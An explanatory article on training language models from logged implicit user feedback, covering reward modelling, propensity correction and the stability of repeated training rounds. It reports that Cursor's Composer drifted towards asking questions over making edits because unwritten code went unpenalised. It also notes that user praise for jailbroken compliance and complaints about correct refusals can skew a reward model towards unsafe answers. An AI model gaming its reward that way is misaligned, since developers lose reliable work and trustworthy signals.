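# Off-policy alignment from logged implicit user feedback, and whether it stays stable without human annotation

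## What is off-policy learning from logged user feedback, and what would count as stable?

Off-policy learning from logged user feedback trains a language model on records of past use. A deployed chatbot logs what people asked, what it answered and what they did next. The next action gives some evidence about the answer, since someone who rephrases the same question was probably not satisfied. The learning is "off-policy" when the logged answers came from a model other than the one being trained, often an older version or another company's product. Much of the interest comes from cost, because the standard way of aligning a model (fitting its behaviour to what people want) depends on paying people to judge answers, while any product with users already accumulates logs.

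Learning from logged user feedback predates chatbots. Recommendation engines have long used clicks as their training signal, as Levine notes in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried a similar approach with logs from eBay's machine translation in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*. Users' ratings on a five-star scale were too unreliable to bring significant improvements, but feedback inferred from a cross-language search task did help.

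### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to improve decisions from their consequences, this kind of rule is called a policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the text so far the state, the next token the action and the full answer the trajectory.

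Take the prompt "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?", which comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Suppose a policy gives a probability of one half to the bare word "YES" and one half to "YES, water is wet." Suppose also that the bare word deserves a reward of 1 and the sentence, which ignores the instruction, a reward of 0. The expected reward is then 0.5, and training should move probability towards the bare word. In general,

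$$J(\theta)=\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is the share of prompt $x$ in some collection $\mathcal{D}$. This is the average reward $r$ over prompts drawn from the collection and answers drawn from the policy.

The reward can be computed directly from users' actions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types, is trained. In the paper's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns $0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$ on average, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 0.25. This reward requires no human labels, but people still chose the values for acceptance and rejection, which determine how readily Tab shows suggestions.

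### The usual route through paid comparisons

For most questions put to a chatbot there is no accept button. The usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices a reward model learns to give every answer a score. The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives in an equivalent form:

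$$\Pr(\text{judge picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Here $d$ is the score of answer $y_1$ minus the score of answer $y_2$, and the fraction converts this difference into the probability that $y_1$ is preferred. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Comparisons are expensive to collect. In *Preference Data*, Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches.

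The last step is to adjust the policy so that its answers score higher. The basic tool is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that raises the quantity after it fastest. On the left, that quantity is the expected reward $J$. On the right, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable, and the reward $r(x,y)$ scales the step. A positive reward makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers, as in the formula for $J$. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms usually replace the raw reward with an "advantage", a measure of how much better the answer did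 than average.

Most implementations also hold the policy near a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before the run. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. If the reference splits its probability evenly between "YES" and the full sentence, moving to 90% and 10% gives a divergence of about 0.37, and moving everything to "YES" gives about 0.69. The penalty depends on how far the probabilities move, whether the move is an improvement or not.

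### What a log holds

A log record is a triple $(x,y,o)$, where the context $x$ is the conversation up to and including the latest request, $y$ is the answer, and $o$ is the user's next action. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only messages as $o$, but a product can also record that the user copied the answer, edited it or left. One conversation yields several records, each with a longer context than the one before. Their 14,000 conversations yielded about 50,000 records.

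In the water example, $x$ is the request for a yes or no, $y$ is "YES, water is wet." and $o$ is the complaint "I said YES or NO only." A human reader can see what went wrong, but the record contains no score and no second answer to the same prompt that a reward model could use as a comparison. The simplest way to turn the complaint into a reward, giving the whole answer −1, would also lower the probability of the token "YES", which the user wanted.

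A further difficulty is that the policy gradient averages over answers from the model in training, $y\sim\pi_\theta$, but logged answers can come from other models. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers. A complaint about GPT-3.5's long sentence may concern a mistake that Qwen3 would never make. Importance weights, which rescale each record by how much more likely its answer is under the new policy than under the old, can correct for this in principle, but they require the old policy's probabilities, which WildChat does not include.

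### Three pairs of terms

Data is on-policy when the model being trained produced the answers, and off-policy otherwise. Strictly, a single update makes the last batch off-policy, because an earlier version of the model wrote it. For this reason, Tab's developers release a new version and collect fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean only that the answers came from the current family of models. It makes sense to treat the property as a matter of degree, since a log from last week's version is usually a milder problem than a log from a competitor's model.

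Online and offline describe whether new data arrives. Offline training works from a fixed log, and users see nothing new until the run is over. The two pairs come apart in what Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the classic off-policy setting, where a system learns from a store of old experience but keeps adding to it. They warn that many methods which cope with old data in that setting fail when collection stops altogether. For a chatbot the reason is easy to see. If training comes to overrate a kind of answer that the log hardly contains, no user ever gets the chance to object. (The term "batch learning" is best avoided here. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), it can mean offline training or a method that gathers new data one batch at a time.)

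Researchers use the terms "implicit feedback" and "explicit feedback" inconsistently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner et al., 2024) reports a common definition in which people give explicit feedback consciously, while implicit feedback is information that a system has to process indirectly, such as a facial expression. The mouse movements and eye gaze collected for *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) are implicit by this definition. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes training a Meta model on heart reactions and calls them implicit, but they don't fit the definition, because a user has to press and hold a message and then choose the heart. This happens on about 0.1% of messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, classifies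 the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as explicit feedback. Users pressed them on 0.6% of turns, whereas about 83% of turns followed an answer and so could reveal something through their wording.

The purpose of an act is a more useful test of whether feedback is implicit than whether the user gave it consciously. Rephrasing, correcting, copying and leaving are part of getting something done, and any verdict on the answer is a by-product. A thumb or a heart exists to express a verdict, so it is explicit feedback, even when it comes from a volunteer rather than a paid annotator. Consciousness is a poor test because the user who typed "I said YES or NO only" did so on purpose, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, still count such corrections as implicit. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) also describes people who deliberately change their browsing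 to steer a recommendation feed.

The table places four systems on all three scales. One system, from *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), has small models do shopping and customer-service tasks with simulated users by day, then retrains them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted.

| System | Who wrote the training answers | New user reactions during training? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
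| Tab (Jackson and colleagues) | The current model, or one a couple of hours old | Yes | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion |
| Nightly training (Kongsilp) | The model itself, over recent days | Yes, from simulated users | Replies, new requests, silence |
| Meta's chatbot (Han and colleagues) | The current model | No; a reward model stands in for users | Heart reactions from an earlier log |
| WildChat training (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | No | The user's next message |

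Meta's case combines on-policy and off-policy learning. The policy learned from its own new answers, but a reward model fitted to old user reactions scored them. The mismatch between old and new answers therefore arises when the reward model scores answers, rather than when the policy learns from them.

### What "without annotation" can mean

Papers in this area often say that they need no human labels. The claim comes in at least four grades.

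1. No labels for this run. Nobody judged answers for the training in question, but the pipeline may reuse the products of earlier judging. The main experiment of Kleine Buening and colleagues belongs here. Its conversations came from *WildFeedback* (2024), a subset of WildChat that GPT-4 selected with rubrics drawn from chats where thumb ratings were available. Human experts then checked GPT-4's classifications.
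2. No labels except those in the starting model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on a random sample of WildChat, which removes the filter. What remains is the model they began with, Qwen3-8B, whose developers had already trained it to follow instructions.
3. Labels replaced by another model's judgement. For one version of his judge, Kongsilp had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, label user reactions under a written guide, and a small model learned to imitate those labels. The human part has shrunk to the guide and to whatever went into the larger model.
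4. Labels kept only for safety or evaluation. Cursor's coding agent Composer learns from user reactions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, run every new version through test suites before release.

Filtering the conversations by grade can make a measurable difference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 with the filtered conversations and to 50.7 with a random sample. On a set of hard maths and coding prompts, it gained 1.5 points with the filtered conversations and lost 0.6 with the random sample. These results come from one model and one random sample, so the exact sizes mean little, but part of the headline gain does seem to depend on the filter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that their method works best when the starting model can already interpret follow-up messages reliably,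 and that the signal looks weaker in smaller or less instruction-tuned models. Training can use a complaint partly because earlier human labelling helped the model interpret it.

A system can also look closer to the fourth grade than it is. Han and colleagues present their method as alignment directly to users, but they trained both the helpfulness and the safety reward models on annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the heart reactions had a weight of 0.1 in one trained version and 0.3 in the other.

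### Three senses of "stable"

Optimisation stability means that, within a single training run, the objective stays bounded and the model keeps producing well-formed answers. Failure is usually easy to spot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) mentions repeated text, switches of language and many special characters. Behavioural stability means that training preserves the abilities, honesty and safety that the feedback does not measure. Stability over rounds means that gains persist when each updated model produces the data for the next update.

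A run can be stable in the first sense and fail in the second, because the objective includes only what its designers put into it. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and ended up with models fit to deploy to real users. But the more weight they gave to heart reactions, the more the helpfulness score fell, and too much weight produced a model that added farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, since dropping padding and dropping warnings can move a model equally far from the reference. Better ratings from human judges don't guarantee stability in the second sense either. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a chatbot tuned towards longer conversations beat the baseline in annotators' overall ratings, but signals of this kind tended to increase controversial or unfriendly messages.

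Conversely, an objective with no lower bound can still yield a good model if the developers stop training early enough. This approach is fragile because knowing when to stop normally requires a test set with trustworthy answers.

One good update is weak evidence that the tenth will be good. After the first update, the log fills with the model's own answers and users' reactions to them, so any error in reading those reactions feeds into the next version. For the first two weeks of Kongsilp's shopping experiments, the most careful judge of user reactions kept four of five models close to the level reached by training on true outcomes. A two-week experiment would have missed the later decline. By day 60, these models had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. The accepted examples were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them.

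A training loop's measured reward can also stay high while the model's behaviour drifts. At one point Composer's training favoured asking the user a clarifying question over making a risky edit, because unwritten code could not be penalised. The share of responses containing edits began to fall, and Jackson and colleagues noticed only because they were tracking that share separately from the reward.

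## What does user behaviour reveal about the quality of an answer?

Most messages that follow a chatbot's answer contain no verdict on it. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages themselves. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the answer, and the other 14% were follow-up questions about it, which may hint at interest.

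The signal is mostly negative as well as sparse. People who get what they want tend to move on, so this sample contained about 17 complaints for every expression of approval. Such a log therefore provides many examples of what a model should avoid and few of what it should repeat.

Counts of user feedback depend heavily on how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations by hand, message by message. In the 34 that came from WildChat, 30 of the users' second messages (88%) contained feedback. Their definition covers praise, rephrasing, requests for missing information, and pointing out a mistake with or without correcting it. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback because it implies that the first plot was inadequate. Peng and colleagues instead instructed gpt-oss-120b to treat a follow-up question as neutral if it shows no clear sign of approval or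 annoyance. Thirty-four conversations are a small sample, but the gap between 18% and 88% comes mostly from the difference in definitions.

Feedback under the broader definition is harder to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues agreed fairly well with each other on whether a message contained feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples in its prompt, found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. A training set built with this detector would miss most of the feedback in the log.

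### Praise and complaints that mislead

Users sometimes complain about an answer because it was right. For example, they may object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and a naive pipeline would record the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues looked for such cases among the complaints in their training data and corrected 572, out of about 186,000 records in total.

These few corrections had a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on the records and tested whether it could pick the better of two answers. On dangerous prompts, where the better answer is a refusal, the 4-billion-parameter version was right 90.4% of the time. Without the 572 corrections it was right 28.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On harmless prompts, where the better answer is a helpful one, the uncorrected version scored 97.0% and the corrected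 one 72.0%. So the uncorrected model favoured compliance almost regardless of the request, while the corrected one favoured refusal somewhat too often. Scores for chat, maths and code moved by only about a point either way, so a developer who tracked only those three would have missed this failure of behavioural stability.

Praise has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues ran thousands of user messages through a toxicity classifier and found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of conversations from a site where people compare models. In the examples they read, users praised the model for complying with improper requests. Some users of the comparison site also praised a model to encourage it while they were trying to get it to break its safety rules. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward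 some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to remove.

Despite these two findings, most complaints concern answers that were unsatisfactory. Liu and colleagues estimate that refusals make up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the share was about the same among answers that drew complaints, praise or neither. But a few hundred misleading complaints can be enough to reverse a reward model's preferences on a topic that the log rarely covers.

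### Does the content of a complaint help?

A developer can learn from a complaint that an answer failed, and often why. Liu and colleagues tested whether the reason adds anything. They collected answers that had drawn complaints and asked GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write replacements. GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer and the complaint in one condition, and only the original request in another. As a control, it also answered requests from randomly chosen conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers from each condition.

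They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded both. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
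| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| After a complaint, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| After a complaint, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench and hurt both on WildBench. Training on LMSYS gave similar results, except that Mistral gained nothing on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement came simply from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since training on randomly chosen conversations, with or without complaints, raised its WildBench score from −19.0 to 56.2. Choosing conversations where users had complained, without using the complaint's content, did not help on that benchmark.

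Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the questions. Short questions leave a lot unsaid, so a model that has learned to guess users' unstated wishes does well on them. WildBench requests are usually explicit, so the same guessing can make a model depart from what the user wrote.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the evaluation is at fault instead, because language models used as judges overlook the improvements that feedback makes possible. To test this on answers with known faults, they took 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and maths, with answers by OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways: reversing a cause and its effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a command that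 deletes inactive users became one that deletes all users. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint about each fault.

Two models then revised the damaged answers, once with the complaint and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the fault. The researchers repeated the procedure on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| Faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
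|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every row. Even a bare "wrong" raised the rate on planted faults by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. But when the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it often picked the wrong one. On real conversations, it preferred the revision Gemini made without feedback in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback in 33%. The rest were ties.

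Some of those choices may be reasonable, since both revisions could have fixed the fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where only the revision made with feedback had succeeded. For planted faults, the judge picked the successful revision 55% of the time when Gemini wrote the revisions and 81% when Qwen did. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. Revisions made with feedback more often corrected the substance, while those made without it more often changed tone or formatting, and the judge seems to have been swayed by these surface changes. The judge also did worst on faults that a strong model could not find unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on faults it had fixed without feedback and 72% on faults it had fixed only with feedback.

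The evidence from planted faults is fairly strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and human annotators agreed well with the automatic check of whether a revision had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81). The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. The kappa was only 0.24, and a revision counted as fixed if it did what the complaint asked, which a model that never saw the complaint could only guess. The judge's choices between pairs of revisions have also not been properly checked against human choices. The researchers tried such comparisons with annotators on a small scale and found them very difficult, because the answers were long and often required specialist knowledge.

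This result weakens the case that users' complaints are useless, because a judge may be wrong to give a low score to an answer shaped by feedback. It doesn't show that training on complaints works, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers one at a time and trained no model. The way they filtered feedback also suggests another explanation for the losses on WildBench. Before their experiment, they removed feedback that expressed a personal preference, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Only 48% of the real feedback remained. Liu and colleagues didn't filter their feedback this way, so their models may have learned to apply some users' personal preferences to everyone, which a competent judge should mark down.

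The blind spot also matters for methods that replace annotators with a language model. If that model filters user complaints, it may discard the ones containing information that the model being trained could not infer on its own.

### Reading behaviour

Users also reveal something about an answer while they read it. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements, and eye movements through ordinary webcams, while paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk questioned chatbots about topics from Wikipedia. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 questions. For 695 of these questions, the worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better, and the researchers tried to predict that choice.

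The text of the answers was almost no help in predicting which one a worker chose. A reward model that read only the question and both answers was right 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any training on the data, reached 53%. The answers came from capable models on subjects that the workers didn't know well, so obvious errors were rare. Adding features of the workers' behaviour, such as how long they spent on each answer and how far down they read, raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, since accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse and only to 63% without gaze. The mouse is informative partly because people have to scroll to finish a long answer, and they tend to finish the ones they like.

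Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable and the other less so. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale. Training on preferences predicted from the text alone improved scores by 0.12 points. Adding mouse data to the predictions raised the gain to 0.35, but adding gaze as well lowered it to 0.19, even though the reward model was slightly more accurate. Training on the workers' own stated choices improved scores by 0.11, less than training on the predictions made from their behaviour, perhaps because the predictions included a degree of confidence that training could use and the stated choices did not.

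The increase in accuracy from 55% to 64% is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features by fitting a model to all the data, including the test examples. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task and knew they would have to rate what they read, and 27 of them did most of the tasks. Someone glancing at a chatbot's answer may move the mouse quite differently.

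The method still needs annotation, because the reward model learned what a slow scroll means from the workers' stated preferences. The model also can't score an answer that no one has read, so every new round of training requires showing new answers to users. This is a serious limit when training from a fixed log, because the trained policy will produce answers for which no reading behaviour exists.

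### Real users compared with simulated ones

Many experiments avoid these difficulties by using a language model to play the user. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, measured how much easier this makes the problem. They compared training logs from MemoryBench and WildFB. MemoryBench is a benchmark for learning from past interactions, and its feedback came from a user simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus. WildFB consists of real WildChat records that Peng and colleagues assembled for WildReward.

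A second model, Qwen3.7-Max, rated the first piece of feedback in each task without being told where it came from. Feedback counted as fully usable if it was about the answer, gave grounds for diagnosing what was wrong, was specific, and was something a model could act on. Simulated feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of tasks and real feedback in 50.4%. The two logs contain different kinds of task, but reweighting them to the same mix changed the rates only slightly, to 96.7% and 54.0%.

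Real logs contain a smaller share of usable feedback than the second figure suggests, because WildFB leaves out the neutral messages, which made up 82% of the original sample. If half of the remaining 18% is usable, that is only about one follow-up in eleven. This estimate is rough because Peng and colleagues used slightly different labelling rules for the sample and the final dataset.

Part of the gap may come from the definition of "usable". A message such as "Thanks, this solves it" is informative about quality, but it probably wouldn't count as usable because it is neither specific nor a request for change. Li and colleagues also had one Qwen model rate the writing of another, and Qwen3.7-Max may interpret messages in a familiar style more easily. Neither seems likely to account for a difference of more than 40 percentage points.

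Success with simulated users is therefore evidence that a method can learn from clear feedback, but little evidence that it can find such feedback in a real log or ignore the rest. A simulator whose users explain their dissatisfaction 97 times out of 100 removes much of the problem that a method for real logs has to solve. A simulator designed to give vague reactions or none would be a fairer test. Kongsilp's shopping experiments, for example, included silence as a possible reaction.

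### When most answers get no reaction

Typed complaints are recorded in the log, but actions such as copying are logged only when they happen, so a user who doesn't copy an answer leaves no record. The rare heart reactions in Meta's chatbot are an extreme case. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why a developer can't simply treat a missing reaction as dislike. Satisfied users often do nothing, and some answers are much more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, people copy a useful fact into a document, but they rarely copy a remark from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. The probability that a user would react to a given answer is called its reaction propensity.

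Ignoring the second point can reverse a ranking. Suppose that people ask why a spreadsheet total is wrong. Answer A offers a new formula to paste in. Answer B explains that one cell contains text instead of a number. A product shows each answer to 1,000 users:

| | A: formula | B: explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 900 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 50% | 10% |
| Copies in the log | 300 | 90 |
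| Score if silence means dislike | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Score after dividing by the reaction propensity | 0.60 | 0.90 |

B is the better answer, but users copied A more than three times as often. A policy trained on the raw scores would learn to give formulas because they are easy to copy. More data wouldn't help, since the ratio of copies would stay the same.

Dividing by the reaction propensity restores the right order, but a real log doesn't contain that number. Wang and colleagues propose a method, ImplicitRM, that tries to estimate it together with the users' satisfaction. The method starts from a simple model of how a copy comes about:

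$$c = s\cdot a.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, $a$ is 1 if the user was inclined to react, and $c$ is 1 if the log shows a copy. Each is 0 otherwise. A copy requires both $s = 1$ and $a = 1$, so users who liked the answer but were not inclined to react look the same in the log as users who disliked it, whether or not they were inclined to react.

Two small neural networks sit on top of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. One estimates $p$, the probability that the user liked the answer. The other estimates $t$, the reaction propensity. From these, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a silent user liked the answer anyway:

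$$w=\frac{p\,(1-t)}{1-p\,t}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the user likes the answer but doesn't copy it. The denominator is the total probability that the user doesn't copy it. For answer B, with $p=0.9$ and $t=0.1$, the formula gives $0.81/0.91$, or about 0.89, so the absence of a copy is barely evidence against B. For answer A, with $p=0.6$ and $t=0.5$, it gives $0.30/0.70$, or about 0.43.

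ImplicitRM then trains the first network on the following loss, averaged over the $N$ answers in the log (leaving out a small constant in the original formula for $w$):

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(c_i+(1-c_i)\,w_i\big)\log p_i+(1-c_i)(1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

A copied answer counts fully as liked. An answer that drew no reaction counts as liked with weight $w$ and as disliked with weight $1-w$. A loss of the same form trains the second network to predict which users were inclined to react. Each training step computes the weights from the current estimates and holds them fixed while it adjusts both networks.

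Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer could compute if every user's satisfaction were known. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities, and so $w$, to be correct. The underlying model also assumes that a copy always signals approval, and that for a given prompt and answer, whether a user is inclined to react does not depend on whether they liked the answer. Both assumptions are easy to doubt, since someone may copy a bad answer to show a colleague its flaws, and delighted users may be more inclined to react than mildly satisfied ones.

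The requirement that $w$ be correct is the hardest to meet, because the log shows only how often users copy an answer, which is the product of $p$ and $t$. For answer B that product is 0.09, which is equally consistent with a good answer that people seldom copy ($p=0.9$, $t=0.1$) and a bad answer that the few users who like it nearly always copy ($p=0.1$, $t=0.9$). If training starts from the second pair, $w$ is about 0.01, the loss pushes the average $p$ towards 0.10, and the wrong estimate doesn't change. The two losses are symmetric, so they don't determine which network measures liking and which measures the inclination to react. In practice both networks share information across many answers, and the underlying language model may help them reach a sensible solution, but the log can't guarantee one. A small set of direct ratings could resolve the ambiguity, but collecting them would require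 human annotators again.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets that already contained quality or safety labels. They hid most of the labels and generated artificial reactions, so the "users" never existed. The measure was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model's scores explain:

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
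|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM scored highest on all three datasets. It beat the naive approach by a wide margin and the best of about fifteen existing methods by 0.03 to 0.05. On the safety data, removing either of its two corrections lowered its score from 0.79 to between 0.65 and 0.68. Its advantage over the naive approach was largest when reactions were rare. On UltraFeedback, that advantage was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users reacted and 0.10 when 90% did.

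However, the simulation leaves out the difficulty that the spreadsheet example illustrates. Whether a simulated user reacted depended only on the hidden label, so a satisfied user was as likely to react to a chat as to a factual answer. Treating silence as dislike then pushes scores down, but the better answer still gets more reactions on average. The experiments therefore show that ImplicitRM can recover the level of satisfaction when many satisfied users stay silent, but not that it can correct a ranking that uneven reactions have reversed.

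The safety results need similar caution. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their reward models, the share of safe responses to HarmBench's harmful requests was 84% with the naive reward model and 93% with ImplicitRM, as scored by DeepSeek-V3.2. But the simulated users "liked" an answer when its label marked it as less harmful. Real users in WildChat and LMSYS sometimes praised a model for answering requests that it should have refused, so a reward model that recovered their preferences perfectly could make a policy less safe.

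Human judgement also enters this pipeline through the fixed language model under the two networks, which was already a reward model in the main experiments. The method doesn't depend entirely on starting from a reward model, since it also worked on top of Qwen3-8B, where $R^2$ on the safety data rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

### WildReward's labels and where they come from

Peng and colleagues discard neutral messages and learn from the rest, so they don't need to estimate reaction propensity. They sort what users type into five levels: outright rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, positive engagement (as in "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?") and explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral level leaves four, numbered 1 to 4. A lack of reaction therefore does no harm during training, but the remaining records still over-represent the kinds of answer that people bother to comment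 on.

The labels are ordinal, which means that their order matters but the distances between them have no fixed size. A correction is better than a rejection, but nobody knows by how much. WildReward therefore learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each answer: is its label above 1, above 2, above 3? If $q_k$ is the model's probability that the label is above $k$, the loss for an answer with label $\ell$ is

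$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(\ell>k)\log q_k+\mathbb{I}(\ell\le k)\log(1-q_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For an answer that drew positive engagement ($\ell=3$), training pushes $q_1$ and $q_2$ up and $q_3$ down. The final reward is $1+q_1+q_2+q_3$. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, a little over halfway up the scale. Adding the probabilities in this way makes each step worth one point, so the equal distances that the loss avoids return in the score.

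Scores based on user behaviour need only one answer per record, which is all a log usually has, whereas paired comparisons need two. The scores are also easier to compare across prompts, because a reward model trained on pairs learns which of two answers to a question is better, but not whether either is good.

The model gpt-oss-120b labelled the training records, without human annotators. It was instructed to infer satisfaction only from the user's latest message. But if that message was unclear, the prompt allowed it to assess the quality of the answer and record a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some labels in WildFB may therefore reflect the model's assessment of an answer rather than anything the user expressed. Peng and colleagues don't report how many.

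A second step relied less on what users wrote. If a neutral message came within two turns of a positive one and was similar enough in meaning, the pipeline relabelled it as positive, on the assumption that a satisfied user had probably been satisfied throughout. This added about 12,310 positive records, an increase of 29%. The researchers checked the assumption on 20 examples, and it held for 90% of them. By the grades in the previous section, WildReward is one of the methods that replace human labels with another model's judgement.

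The resulting reward model is good, but its performance varies across tests. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It also led on a test of picking correct answers. On a test of predicting which answer people prefer, it scored 62.5%, behind the leader's 64.6%, and on RewardBench, an older general test, it trailed by nine points. Peng and colleagues attribute its strength on correctness to real users complaining about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Another possible explanation is that the prompt let gpt-oss-120b grade some answers on their merits, which would have passed its knowledge of what is correct into the labels. Retraining without that option would show which explanation matters more.

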